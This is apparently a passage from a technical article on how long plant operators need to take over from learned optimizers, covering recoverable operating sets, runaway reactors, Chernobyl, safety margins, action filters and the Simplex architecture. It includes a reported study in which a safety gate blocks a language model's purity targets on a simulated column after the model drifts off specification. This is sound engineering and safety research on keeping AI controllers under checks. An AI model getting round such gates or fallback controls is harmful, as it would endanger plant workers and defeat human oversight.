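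Regulators have had to decide how long to give drivers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. After such a system asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving, although it may slow down, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system stops the car itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to do so. In a severe failure, it may begin at once. For a foreseeable event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. A car that continues at 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at the normal limit of 4 m/s² takes about 19 seconds and 520 metres to stop.

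In the lognormal illustration, about one driver in 600 would not have responded after ten seconds. Regulation 157 can allow this because the car can reach a safe state without the driver. Newer rules may replace it for some cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Under an amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules would fall outside Regulation 157.

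### What carries over to a plant

The skewed spread in drivers' takeover times should carry over to plants, because it comes mostly from people and their circumstances. One operator will be looking at the right screen when the alarm sounds, while another will be on the phone about a different unit or will misread the first trend. A plant that times a few drills and takes the average will underestimate the time it needs to allow. The chance that five drills include even one of the slowest 5% of takeovers is less than one in four.

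Urgency probably affects operators too, but in a plant it can be hard to see. A driver who sees a crashed vehicle ahead knows they must act immediately. A column that drifts towards flooding over half an hour looks much the same from one minute to the next, so the operator may finish another job first. This is reasonable if half an hour really is available, but the drift may speed up. If urgency does affect operators, a drill with plenty of time gives a poor estimate of how they will perform with little, and vice versa, so drills should allow the same amount of time as the event they simulate.

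The gap between first input and regained control is likely to be longer in a plant than in a car. An operator can put a valve on manual and move it within seconds, but the temperature may take several minutes to respond. If the plant's records show only when the operator switched to manual, they leave out most of the takeover.

Drivers' takeover times can't be applied directly to plants, because a driver is alone at the controls and process operators work in teams. A colleague may notice the problem first or already know its cause, which saves time. But the team also has to agree on who does what, and may have to send someone out to a valve. Whether a team is faster than one person depends on the fault and on how well the team has prepared.

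Plants also respond over minutes to hours, while a car responds to the steering wheel almost at once. A driver who steers too little sees it immediately and steers more, but an operator may not know for ten minutes whether a change in steam was large enough. The slowness also helps, because many faults in a plant take minutes or hours to become dangerous.

Drivers already know how a car behaves when they take it back at 100 km/h. They have driven at that speed many times, and turning the wheel has the same effect whether a person or a computer was driving a moment ago. A learned optimizer may hand over a column at a pressure and reflux that its operators have never run by hand, which is more like giving a driver back the car at 250 km/h.

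Bainbridge's manual operators allowed themselves a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get oriented, about 330 to 660 times the average for drivers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the operators were preparing for a whole shift and had no emergency to deal with. They could probably have taken over sooner if necessary. The students on the simulated ship needed 25 seconds to respond after an interruption. The time to get oriented in most plants probably lies between these two figures, but that range is too wide to design with.

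### Building a plant takeover time from its parts

Engineers can narrow the range by estimating each part of the takeover separately:

takeover time = noticing + orienting + n × (deciding + acting + waiting for the process)

Here n is the number of corrections the operator makes before the process is safely under control.

Noticing lasts from the warning until an operator attends to it. If there is no alarm for the fault, timing has to start when the first sign appears on a screen, and noticing can become the longest stage. Orienting means finding out which variables are moving, what the optimizer has been doing with the valves, and whether the fault lies in the plant, a sensor or the optimizer. Deciding includes any call to a supervisor for permission to switch the optimizer off. Acting includes switching every affected loop to manual and walking to any valve that has no remote control.

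An operator's correction has no visible effect during the dead time. After that, many processes respond roughly like a first-order system, which completes 63% of the eventual change in one time constant and 95% in three. The variable has to turn round before it reaches a constraint, but the operator usually has to watch for longer, often for a good part of a time constant, to judge whether the correction was large enough.

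This example uses invented figures, in minutes, for a column whose pressure drop is rising towards flooding. The slow case for each part is the time that operators exceed in one takeover out of twenty.

| Part | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Orienting | 4 | 12 |
| Deciding | 1 | 4 |
| Acting | 1 | 3 |
| Waiting for the process | 8 | 10 |
| **Total with one correction** | **14.5** | **31** |
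| **Total with two corrections** | **24.5** | **48** |

In the typical case, the operator moves the first valve after 6.5 minutes, less than half of the total time. A second correction adds ten minutes, which is longer than all the work before the first wait. An unfamiliar operating point adds time at this stage because an operator who misjudges the effect of the steam valve has to wait, see that the pressure drop is still too high, and try again. An operator who knows the column may need only one correction.

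Adding up the slow cases is too cautious if the parts vary independently, since few operators will be slow at every part of the same takeover. But a confusing fault can slow noticing, orienting and deciding together. If all the parts rise and fall together, the sum is exactly the total that one takeover in twenty exceeds. Designers without data on how the parts vary together can use the sum as their time budget and reduce it if drill results justify that.

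Simulator drills can supply the human parts. The process part has to come from a test or model at the operating point where the optimizer runs the column, because the dead time and time constant there may differ from those the operators know. The breakdown also shows where improvements would help. Zhang and colleagues concluded that new kinds of warning would save drivers little time, and that designers should work harder on preparing drivers and giving them enough time. In the invented example, a perfect alarm would save at most 2 of the 31 minutes in the slow case, while halving the time to get oriented would save 6.

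## Working out which operating points a human can recover

A takeover that needs 30 minutes is quick enough at some operating points and far too slow at others. Engineers can estimate how long the plant stays controllable after the optimizer stops. Checking the readings against the limits isn't enough, because a plant can be within every limit and already be impossible to recover.

### Inside every limit and still lost

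The usual definitions come from the Simplex architecture, a design in which a capable but unproven controller runs a machine while a simpler, verified controller stands by. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) calls a state admissible if it violates none of the safety conditions. A state is recoverable if the standby controller could take over there and keep every later state admissible. The set of recoverable states therefore depends on the standby controller, and a slower or weaker one has a smaller set even when the plant and its limits are the same.

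The two sets differ because physical systems take time to respond. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) note in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* that the recoverable set has to allow for the system's inertia. A car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything, but nobody can stop it in time.

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, computed the set of recoverable states for a simulated chemical reactor. A reactant flows in and turns into product, releasing heat that a cooling jacket carries away. The temperature must stay between 345 and 355 K and the reactant concentration between 0 and 1 mol/L. The controller can change only the coolant temperature, between 285 and 315 K. Bo and colleagues looked for the largest set of states in which some coolant temperature always keeps the reactor inside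 the set. This is the recoverable set for the best possible controller, so an operator who can adjust only the coolant can't do better.

The set covers the whole permitted temperature range but only part of the concentration range, because at high concentrations the reaction can heat the reactor faster than the coolant can cool it. Suppose the reactor is at 350 K, in the middle of its range, and contains 0.8 mol/L of reactant. By their equations, the reaction heats it by about 167 K per minute, while the coldest coolant can cool it by only about 136 K per minute. Even at full cooling, the temperature passes 355 K in less than ten seconds. The concentration limit of 1 mol/L is the strength of the feed, so it doesn't indicate where cooling becomes insufficient.

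A learned controller can also let a plant leave the recoverable set, especially if it was trained to stay inside the physical limits instead. Bo and colleagues trained some policies with a reward for staying inside the recoverable set and others with a reward for staying inside the physical limits. They started each policy from 10,000 recoverable states. The first kind let the reactor leave the set in 8.42% of runs on average, and the second kind in 34.30%.

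### The operator as the fallback

Researchers usually assume the fallback is a program. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) mentions takeover by a human expert as one possible fallback, but describes fallback design in general as an open area of research. Most of the definitions also apply when the fallback is a person, with some changes.

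The operator's first correction takes effect only after a delay T, which includes noticing, orienting, deciding, acting and any dead time in the process. During T, the frozen valves or the faulty optimizer determine what the plant does. A state is recoverable by hand if the plant, starting there, crosses no constraint during T and ends in a state where the operator's available moves are enough to control it. T should be a slow takeover time rather than an average one, for the reasons discussed with the driving data.

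An operator also makes few moves, usually one at a time, with a wait after each. The closest formal match is in *CESAR* (2023), which describes a method for deriving safe control rules. Its fallback may change its action only a fixed number of times and must then keep the last action forever. It also can't choose exactly when to act, because each opportunity comes at some point within a window of time. If no changes are allowed, the recoverable states are those where one fixed action is safe indefinitely. In a plant, this would mean setting the valves once and leaving them there. Allowing more changes can make more states recoverable, because the fallback can first move the system into one of those states.

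This kind of fallback only has to bring the system to a safe stop, and plant operators could have the same limited goal. Bringing a column to a safe idle state takes fewer and simpler moves than holding it at the optimizer's operating point, so operators can do it from more states.

Operators may also lack information they need. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with robots that lose part of their sensing. In general, no fallback can then guarantee safety from every state, but some sets of states remain safe without the missing measurement, such as those in which a flying robot sits motionless on the ground with zero control input. In many plants, concentrations come from laboratory samples that may be hours old. An operator who sees 350 K on the reactor's display can't tell whether the concentration is 0.5 mol/L, which the coolant can handle, or 0.8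 mol/L, which it can't. If either is possible, the engineers have to treat the state as unrecoverable.

An operator can sometimes do things that no standby controller can, such as sending a colleague to open a valve by hand. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, argue for keeping several fallback controllers because each can cover states that the others can't. The same reasoning applies to a plant that has both operators and advanced process control.

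*Towards Safe World Models (2026)*, a survey, recommends that designers report a fallback's safe set, control authority, maximum latency and dependence on sensors. When the fallback is an operator, this would mean writing down which valves they can move and how far, how late they can start, and which readings they need.

### Filling, settling and running away

How long an operator has depends on how the plant behaves when nobody corrects it. The examples below use invented figures.

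A tank fills steadily if more liquid flows in than out. The time until it reaches its limit is

t = A · (L_max − L) / (F_in − F_out)

where A is the tank's cross-section, L its level and F the flows. Suppose the cross-section is 2 m², the limit is 2 m, and a fault makes the inflow exceed the outflow by 0.1 m³ per minute. From a level of 1 m, the operator has 20 minutes. If the optimizer was holding the level at 1.8 m, the operator has 4. In both cases, the outlet must also be able to carry at least the inflow, or an early start won't help.

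Other units settle by themselves. If the steam valve on a heater sticks slightly too far open, the temperature rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off where the heater loses as much heat as it receives. Suppose it would eventually rise by 10 degrees, with a time constant of 20 minutes. If the constraint is 12 degrees away, the operator can take all day. With a margin m smaller than 10 degrees, the time until the temperature crosses the constraint is

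t = 20 · ln(10 / (10 − m)) minutes

That gives 13.9 minutes for a 5-degree margin and 2.1 minutes for a 1-degree margin. Here the back-off determines whether anyone needs to take over.

A third kind of unit runs away. In an exothermic reactor, a small rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat and raises the temperature further. Some plants deliberately hold reactors at such unstable temperatures and rely on constant automatic correction. A simple model of the temperature's deviation x from its target is

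dx/dt = (x − K·u) / τ

Here u is the extra cooling beyond what the optimizer was already using, K converts that cooling into the number of degrees it can counteract, and τ is a time constant. If nobody adds cooling, u is zero and a deviation that starts at x0 grows as x0 · exp(t/τ). Cooling can't exceed u_max, so the deviation can shrink only while x is below K·u_max. The latest moment for a takeover is when x reaches that value:

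t* = τ · ln(K·u_max / x0)

With τ = 5 minutes, x0 = 1 degree and K·u_max = 8 degrees, t* is 10.4 minutes. If the optimizer was running with the cooling nearly saturated, so that the spare cooling can counteract only 2 degrees, t* is 3.5 minutes. The displayed temperature can be the same in both cases, so an operator who looks only at that would miss the difference, which shows in the position of the coolant valve.

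An operator can recover the state by hand only if T is shorter than t*. The table shows what happens when the operator applies all the spare cooling at different times.

| Full cooling takes effect after | Deviation by then | Return to target with 8 degrees of spare cooling | Return to target with 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 1.5 degrees | 1.0 min | 6.9 min |
| 6.5 min | 3.7 degrees | 3.1 min | never |
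| 10 min | 7.4 degrees | 12.9 min | never |
| 12 min | 11.0 degrees | never | never |

The typical operator in the earlier takeover example moved the first valve after 6.5 minutes, and the slow one after 21 minutes. If we ignore dead time, the typical operator would save the reactor if it had ample spare cooling but lose it if it had little, and the slow operator would lose it in both cases.

Because t* grows only with the logarithm of the spare cooling, doubling that cooling adds just 3.5 minutes. Triggering the alarm at half the deviation adds the same amount and may cost much less than extra equipment. The reactor may also reach a temperature limit before t*. If damage starts at 5 degrees above target, the operator has only 8.0 minutes, however much cooling is left.

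The formula assumes full cooling arrives instantly. If the coolant valve takes two minutes to open, the deadline comes about one minute earlier. If the operator uses only some of the available controls, it comes earlier still. For example, if 5 of the 8 degrees come from the coolant and 3 from a second control that the operator doesn't use, t* falls to 8.0 minutes.

A cautious first move is also risky. On a unit that settles by itself, operators can make a small change, wait and make another. In this reactor, if an operator responds to the 3.7-degree deviation with 40% of the spare cooling, the temperature keeps rising, only more slowly. If they apply all of it and leave it on, the temperature falls past the target and keeps falling until the reaction dies out. No fixed valve position holds the reactor at this operating point, so somebody has to keep adjusting the valve until the reactor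 is at a stable temperature or shut down.

The same basic limit applies whether a human or an optimizer is in control. Stein (2003) points out in *Respect the Unstable* that no controller with limited power can stabilize an unstable system from every state, and that a limit on how fast the controls move has a similar effect. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002) add in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* that stabilization may be impossible if noise or disturbances require more than the controls can deliver. In *Performance prediction of unstable systems subjected to actuator constraints*, Herman and Franchek use a system's degree of instability and the limits of its actuators to calculate how large a sudden disturbance it can withstand.

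Bo and colleagues' reactor shows how small τ can be. Its most productive steady state within the recoverable set is at 354.98 K, 0.02 K below the limit. Linearizing their equations around that state gives a time constant of about 18 seconds for the unstable part of the motion, so a deviation doubles every 12 or 13 seconds. An operator who needs half a minute to look up from another task would face a deviation five times as large as the one that set off the alarm.

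The operator starts too late to recover the reactor, but someone who was already adjusting the coolant might be able to hold it at this operating point if the measurements arrived promptly. Stein calculates that people can balance a stick as short as about a foot and a half, which falls with a time constant of roughly a fifth of a second.

The policies that Bo and colleagues trained to maximize production settled well away from this point, apparently because the penalty for leaving the set outweighed the extra production. With a weaker penalty, they might have settled closer.

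### Computing the set for a real plant

The runaway example needs only one equation, but a distillation column with 40 trays has at least 80 state variables if engineers track a temperature and a composition on each tray. The three main ways to compute a recoverable set differ a lot in how well they work for a system this large.

The method that needs the least computation uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that depends on the plant's state x and works like stored energy. If V always falls while the fallback is in control, the plant can't move from a state where V is low to one where V is high. Abdi and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which engineers approximate the plant with linear equations and assume a fallback that moves each control in proportion to the deviations. An optimization program then finds the fallback's settings and a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx always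 falls and every constraint holds wherever xᵀPx < 1. The states that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid, and all of them are recoverable as long as the linear equations are accurate. Engineers have used the method for automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16 fighter.

For 80 variables, P has a manageable 3,240 distinct entries, and checking whether a state lies inside the ellipsoid takes almost no time. However, the true set usually lacks the ellipsoid's symmetry. In the reactor, for example, too much and too little reactant are different problems with different limits. Because the ellipsoid has to fit inside the true set, it leaves out many recoverable states, and the plant loses money by avoiding them. The method also needs a fallback that follows a formula, so it suits PID loops or simple APC much better than an operator who waits twelve minutes and then moves one valve.

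Reachability analysis can find the set's actual shape. It calculates every state the plant could reach under the fallback, including the effects of disturbances, and checks whether any of them violates a constraint. The simplest version divides the state space into cells. If each variable's range is split into 100 intervals, a reactor with two variables has 10,000 cells and a unit with six has a trillion. Bo and colleagues used a graph-based algorithm for their two-variable reactor. They warn that another common form of reachability analysis is practical only for systems with few variables or a special structure.

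Other programs track a geometric shape instead of cells. The shape must enclose all the states that the plant could reach, and if it fits loosely, the excess grows with each time step. After enough steps, the program may report a violation that could never happen. More flexible shapes reduce the error but take longer to compute. Jäger and colleagues combine the methods by first proving that the fallback works in a small core region, then using reachability analysis to find further states from which the fallback is sure to bring the plant into that core. They demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot whose position they described with two variables. For a large column, engineers would first have to reduce the model to the few variables that matter most for the hazard.

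The third method is to simulate takeovers. Engineers pick states that the optimizer visits, start the plant's dynamic simulator at each one, let the fallback take over, and record whether the plant crosses a constraint. This works with any simulator, and the computing time depends on the number and length of the runs rather than growing rapidly with the number of variables. The method also works when the fallback is a human, because a short script can stand in for the operator. The script waits for a delay drawn from drill results, moves one valve by the usual amount, waits for the response and repeats. Real operators can then try the states where the script barely succeeds or barely fails.

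Simulation can miss failures because it tests only a sample of states. If 300 runs produce no failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for states drawn in the same way. A state that the optimizer visits once a year may never come up. Engineers also need to repeat the test whenever they retrain the optimizer, because policies trained with identical settings can behave very differently. Bo and colleagues trained 20 such policies and found failure rates ranging from 0.02% to 13.90%.

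For most large plants, simulation is probably the only one of these methods that can represent the operator realistically. A Lyapunov ellipsoid is a useful addition where the first fallback is a conventional controller.

### When the model is wrong

All three methods depend on a model of the plant. Engineers usually fit such models to data from operating points the plant has already visited, but a learned optimizer may move the plant to new ones. If the model is too optimistic about an unvisited region, an optimizer trained on it may move the plant there because of that error. Engineers who use the same model to compute the recoverable set will then also find the region safe. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends an independent check on the commands because the planner and its model may share a mistake. The check helps little if its own model is fitted to the same data.

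In the runaway example, t* is more sensitive to an error in the time constant than to one in the spare cooling, because it is proportional to the time constant but depends only logarithmically on the cooling. If the spare cooling is 30% less effective than the model predicts, t* falls from 10.4 to 8.6 minutes. If the time constant is 3 minutes instead of 5, t* falls to 6.2 minutes.

Engineers can allow for errors by requiring the fallback to succeed for every disturbance up to a stated size. Bo and colleagues did this for disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K, which shrank the recoverable set. They also tested a safety check that used the smaller set but ignored disturbances when it predicted the next state. In 28 of 10,000 runs, the check approved a move and the reactor then left the set. This never happened when the prediction included the worst disturbance. But the guarantee covers only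 errors within the assumed bounds, and nobody knows the right bounds for a region without data.

A plant's limits also change with conditions. Cooling water is warmer in summer, for instance, which reduces the spare cooling. A single set of operating points that is safe all year would be needlessly small in winter. Jäger and colleagues compute in advance separate sets for different ranges of conditions, and their program assembles the appropriate one while the machine is running.

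An inaccurate model can also make a recovery look successful when it isn't. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) describes a simulation in which controllers tried to bring a system back into its safe set without knowing some of its parameters. A controller with no margin for this uncertainty brought the system back inside after 0.7 seconds, but the system then left again, and after five seconds it was further outside than at the start. A controller that adapted its estimates and kept a margin brought the system back in 0.5 seconds and kept it there. An operator should therefore treat a temperature's return to its normal range as weak evidence of recovery, especially if the controls are still at their limits.

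The safest policy is to treat an unvisited operating point as unrecoverable until someone has tested it. Operators can move the plant toward it in small steps, comparing the measured response with the model at each step and recomputing the set of recoverable points before going further. This is slow, and the plant earns less in the meantime.

### When the usual correction makes matters worse

The most dangerous error an operator can make is to correct in the wrong direction. This can happen when the process gain, the change in a controlled variable for each unit of change in a manipulated one, reverses sign. The usual correction then increases the deviation, and the operator may respond by applying more of it. Machine Design, an engineering magazine, describes the same effect in an electric motor with reversed feedback wires, where each correction drives the motor further from its target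 until it runs away at full speed.

Even when the wiring is correct, a gain can reverse, so that a control action has the opposite of its usual effect. An operator who sees the purity of a distillation column's product fall may add steam and reflux, which normally raises it. Close to flooding, the extra vapour carries droplets of liquid up the column, and the purity falls further. An optimizer that pushes a column towards flooding therefore brings the operator closer to the point where the usual correction makes purity worse.

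Optimizers can also settle very close to a point where the effect of a control reverses. In a reactor whose yield peaks at a middle temperature, the optimizer runs at the peak, where the gain from temperature to yield is zero. An operator who learned the job at lower temperatures expects more heat to give more product. But if the reactor has drifted slightly above the peak temperature, adding heat lowers the yield, and adding still more lowers it faster.

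Holding Bo and colleagues' reactor at a higher temperature requires colder coolant, because the reactor produces heat faster when hotter and the coolant has to remove it. The reactor balances at 350 K with coolant at 300 K, but to balance at 354.98 K it needs coolant at 298.68 K. More cooling still lowers the temperature at any given moment, so the operator's immediate reaction to overheating is right. But an operator who tries to run a few degrees hotter by warming the coolant and leaving it there, as they would on a stable unit, sets off a runaway.

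The best-documented reversal in a working plant occurred at Chernobyl in 1986, where people and conventional automation, not a learned optimizer, brought the reactor to its final state. The cooling water also absorbed neutrons, which restrained the chain reaction, while steam absorbed fewer. According to a report on the accident by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, extra steam could weaken or strengthen the reaction, depending on the fuel and on the number of control rods in the core. At full power, other effects kept the reactor stable. Before the accident, Stein recounts, it was running at about 200 megawatts of heat, well below the permitted minimum of 700, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods. In this state, a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power further.

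Inserting the rods should have stopped the reaction, but most of them had a graphite section below the neutron-absorbing part. When such a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, graphite replaced this water at the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger before the absorbing part arrived. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that inserting the rods reduced the overall reaction when the distribution of neutrons over the height of the core peaked in the middle, and increased it when the distribution dipped there.

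The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go in fully, while Stein estimates from the final power rise that the reactor's time constant was between a half and two thirds of a second. In an account first given in 1989, he blames the rods for being too weak and too slow. The IAEA's later report adds that they may at first have acted in the wrong direction. On either account, the reactor was in a state that its main emergency action could not bring it back from.

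The operators had little chance of working this out at the time. The IAEA notes that they had little or no experience of controlling the reactor in that condition, and that they could need to make up to 1,000 control actions an hour at low power. The computer that calculated how much control the remaining rods provided took 10 to 15 minutes per result and was about 50 metres from the control desk.

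Chemical plants rarely change this fast, but engineers can check for the same problem. At each new operating point, they can slightly move each valve that an operator might use and record which way the plant responds, both at first and after it settles. If a unit runs away without its stabilizing controller, they have to leave that controller on during the test. If a valve's effect reverses anywhere in the permitted range, the emergency procedure should use a different valve.

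## Keeping the optimizer within recoverable operating points

Once engineers know which operating points are recoverable, they can keep the optimizer within them by limiting its outputs, keeping it at a distance from the plant's constraints, training it differently, correcting its actions or taking control away from it. The last two methods offer the most protection, but researchers have tested them mainly on vehicles and robots.

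### Limits on the outputs

The easiest restriction to add is a fixed limit on each output, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls clamping. If an output u has to stay between −1 and 1, the plant receives max(−1, min(1, u)) instead of u. A rate limit restricts how much u can change per minute. ENEOS Materials used rules to limit what its column controller could do. Google does something similar for data-centre cooling, which is a working plant but not a chemical one. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how a system that used to recommend settings now controls the cooling directly. According to 9to5Google, neural networks choose actions that meet a set of safety constraints, and the local control system verifies each action before carrying it out.

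A fixed limit does not account for the plant's state. A steam flow that is harmless when the column is lightly loaded can flood it when the feed is high. In Bo and colleagues' simulated reactor, the coolant never left its permitted range, yet the reactor often left the recoverable set.

Rate limits are more useful for takeovers because they slow a faulty optimizer. Suppose opening a steam valve by one percentage point eventually raises a temperature by 0.4 degrees, and the optimizer may move the valve by at most one point per minute. If the unit settles by itself, a faulty optimizer can't raise the temperature faster than 0.4 degrees per minute. But the limit also slows the optimizer's response to a real disturbance.

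### A back-off that includes the operator

The usual back-off covers only normal variation. To include the operator, suppose the optimizer stops without warning. Normal variation may already have carried the temperature zσ above its target, where σ is the standard deviation while the optimizer is running and z is the number of standard deviations the plant wants to cover. The temperature then drifts towards the limit at a rate r until the operator has it under control, which takes a time T. It stays below the limit if

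margin = z·σ + r·T

With z = 2, σ = 2 degrees, r = 0.4 degrees per minute and T = 15 minutes, the margin is 4 + 6 = 10 degrees. Doubling T adds another 6 degrees. T should be a slow takeover time, as before, and r should be the drift rate under a bad disturbance.

The r·T term assumes a steady drift, as in a filling tank. If a heater's temperature would eventually rise by 10 degrees with a time constant of 20 minutes, it rises by 5.3 degrees in the first 15 minutes. A 10-degree allowance is therefore enough for any takeover time. In the runaway reactor with a time constant of 5 minutes, a 1-degree deviation grows to 20 degrees in 15 minutes. No practical margin covers that, so the plant needs a faster takeover.

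The margin added for operator takeover can cancel much of the benefit of better control. Operators who hold the temperature by hand with a standard deviation of 2 degrees need a margin of about 4 degrees, with nothing added for takeover because they are already at the controls. An optimizer that cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 needs only 1 degree for variation, but 6 more for a 15-minute takeover. It can safely run closer to the limit than manual control only if operators can take over in less than 7.5 minutes. It may still save energy in other ways.

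### What the margin costs

Suppose each degree of back-off costs $5 an hour in lost profit and the plant runs 8,000 hours a year, so each degree costs $40,000 a year. The table uses the same variation and drift as the first example.

| Who takes over | T | Margin | Yearly cost of the r·T term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fallback | 1 min | 4.4 degrees | $16,000 |
| Operator with frequent practice | 8 min | 7.2 degrees | $128,000 |
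| Typical operator | 15 min | 10 degrees | $240,000 |
| Slow operator | 30 min | 16 degrees | $480,000 |

An automatic fallback would be worth $224,000 a year to a plant that designs for the 15-minute takeover. If engineers can build, test and maintain one for less, it is cheaper than the margin. The operator still has to take over, but the fallback holds the unit until then. In general, the fallback is worth the yearly cost of a degree, multiplied by r and by the minutes it saves. By the same calculation, practice that cuts the takeover from 15 minutes to 8 is worth $112,000 a year.

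Some limits, such as a purity specification, protect only money. If the optimizer stops unexpectedly twice a year and a late takeover spoils $50,000 of product each time, the operator's part of the margin prevents at most $100,000 of losses a year. If it costs $240,000 a year, it isn't worth keeping. A plant shouldn't give up this margin to save money when the limit protects people.

The cost of a one-degree safety margin varies a lot between processes. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) used simulation to tune these margins, called back-offs. Their program learns to predict the worst violation that will follow each action. It permits an action only if this prediction plus the back-off is below zero, and it adjusts the back-off until violations in simulated runs are as rare as the engineers want.

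In a simulated bioreactor that makes a food colouring, the back-offs reduced the share of runs with a violation from 82% to 1%, while the final product concentration fell by less than 2%. In a simulated chemical reactor with a temperature limit, they reduced that share from 44% to 9%, but the amount of product fell by 22%.

These back-offs allow for uncertainty about the process but not for an operator taking over. Engineers could account for takeovers by stopping the optimizer at random moments in the simulated runs and letting a scripted operator take over, as in the simulated recoverability tests.

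### Penalties during training

An optimizer that loses reward whenever it leaves the recoverable set learns to stay inside it, but nothing stops it from leaving after training, as Bo and colleagues' policies showed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) compares four methods on a simulated aircraft whose pitch angle must not exceed a limit. One method adjusts a penalty for violations during training, but only the method that filters each action avoided all violations.

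Penalties are still useful in combination with a filter. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to balance an inverted pendulum. For some networks, the software replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one and used the safe action for training. For others, it recorded the unrecoverable action with a large penalty and ended the run safely. The researchers then ran each network from the same 1,000 starting states. The networks trained on corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

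The pendulum is a toy problem, but the reason would apply to a plant too. A network doesn't learn to avoid bad actions if its training never includes their consequences. Engineers who train an optimizer behind a filter should also test in simulation how it behaves without the filter.

### Correcting each action

A filter sits between the optimizer and the plant. In the common form that *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes, it searches at each step for a sequence of actions that keeps the predicted state within the limits, while minimizing

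‖u₀ − û‖²

Here û is the action the optimizer proposed and u₀ is the first action of the safe sequence. The plant receives u₀, and the filter repeats the calculation at the next step. If û is safe, the plant receives it unchanged. For example, if the optimizer proposes 62% steam and the model predicts flooding above 60%, the plant receives 60%.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter works the same way with any controller, so engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the controller. This would help whenever they retrain a learned optimizer.

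However, the filter needs a good model. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses a statistical model and relates the probability of staying safe to the model's accuracy. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead learn the filter's parameters directly and can still formally certify safety, but they have tested this only in numerical examples. Most filters also require a measurement or estimate of the full state, which is hard to get where compositions are measured in a laboratory. Jäger and colleagues add that near a boundary, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out valves.

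A filter normally checks whether some sequence of actions would keep the plant safe. That sequence may require precise moves every few seconds, so the filter can allow states from which a computer could recover the plant but an operator could not. Engineers can fix this by having the filter simulate the optimizer's next action, then hold the simulated valves in place for the takeover time, and after that allow only moves an operator would make.

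### A gate on a simulated distillation column

The closest test in a process plant comes from a single-author preprint, *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), which simulated a 40-stage distillation column. A large language model chooses purity targets every five minutes, and a conventional controller carries them out. Before each new target takes effect, a gate runs a copy of the simulated plant 30 minutes ahead. If the copy breaks any of nine constraints, the gate blocks the target and keeps the last one it accepted.

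At one operating point, after the feed flow rose by 20%, the language model responded incorrectly in 6 of 10 runs without the gate. As the column drifted off specification, the model adopted the drifted purity as its new target. In one case, the lighter component's share of the bottom product was heading toward 69% when it should have been 1%. The gate reduced the median accumulated purity error from 6.4 to 0.49.

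However, the gate let the drift begin, because each early target was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate started blocking targets, the last accepted one had already drifted. When the language model proposed returning to the specification, the gate blocked that too, because the simulated move required a negative flow. Rosenthal concludes that the gate contains the problem but doesn't recover from it. Adding one line to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all 10 runs.

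The column would have stayed within its limits while moving steadily away from conditions familiar to an operator. A gate for takeovers should therefore also measure the plant's distance from a fixed, known operating point and, when it blocks a target, return the plant towards that point.

The gate also intervened far too often. Of its 590 interventions, 534 occurred because the 99% purity specification was also one of the safety limits, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one otherwise well-behaved operating point, the gate blocked the first target in all 50 runs. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so the runs ended there. Targets need some margin from the limits the gate enforces.

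### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture takes control away from the optimizer altogether. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for upgrading controllers while a system is running. Besides the unproven advanced controller and the verified baseline controller, it has a decision module that chooses between them. Each cycle runs as follows:

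1. The advanced controller reads the plant's state and proposes an action.
2. The decision module checks whether this action could take the plant out of the baseline controller's recoverable set before the next cycle.
3. If it couldn't, the plant receives the proposed action.
4. If it could, the baseline controller takes over and stays in control.

In the original design, the baseline controller keeps control indefinitely. Phan and colleagues return control to the advanced controller once the system is well inside the boundary, or once a simulation shows that another switch won't be needed soon.

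They also list three ways to write the test in step 2. Suppose the baseline can recover a column at temperatures up to 120 degrees, the temperature can rise by at most 0.4 degrees per one-minute cycle, and it is now 119.7 degrees.

The simplest test doesn't use the proposed action. It shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one cycle, and it switches control to the baseline at 119.6 degrees.

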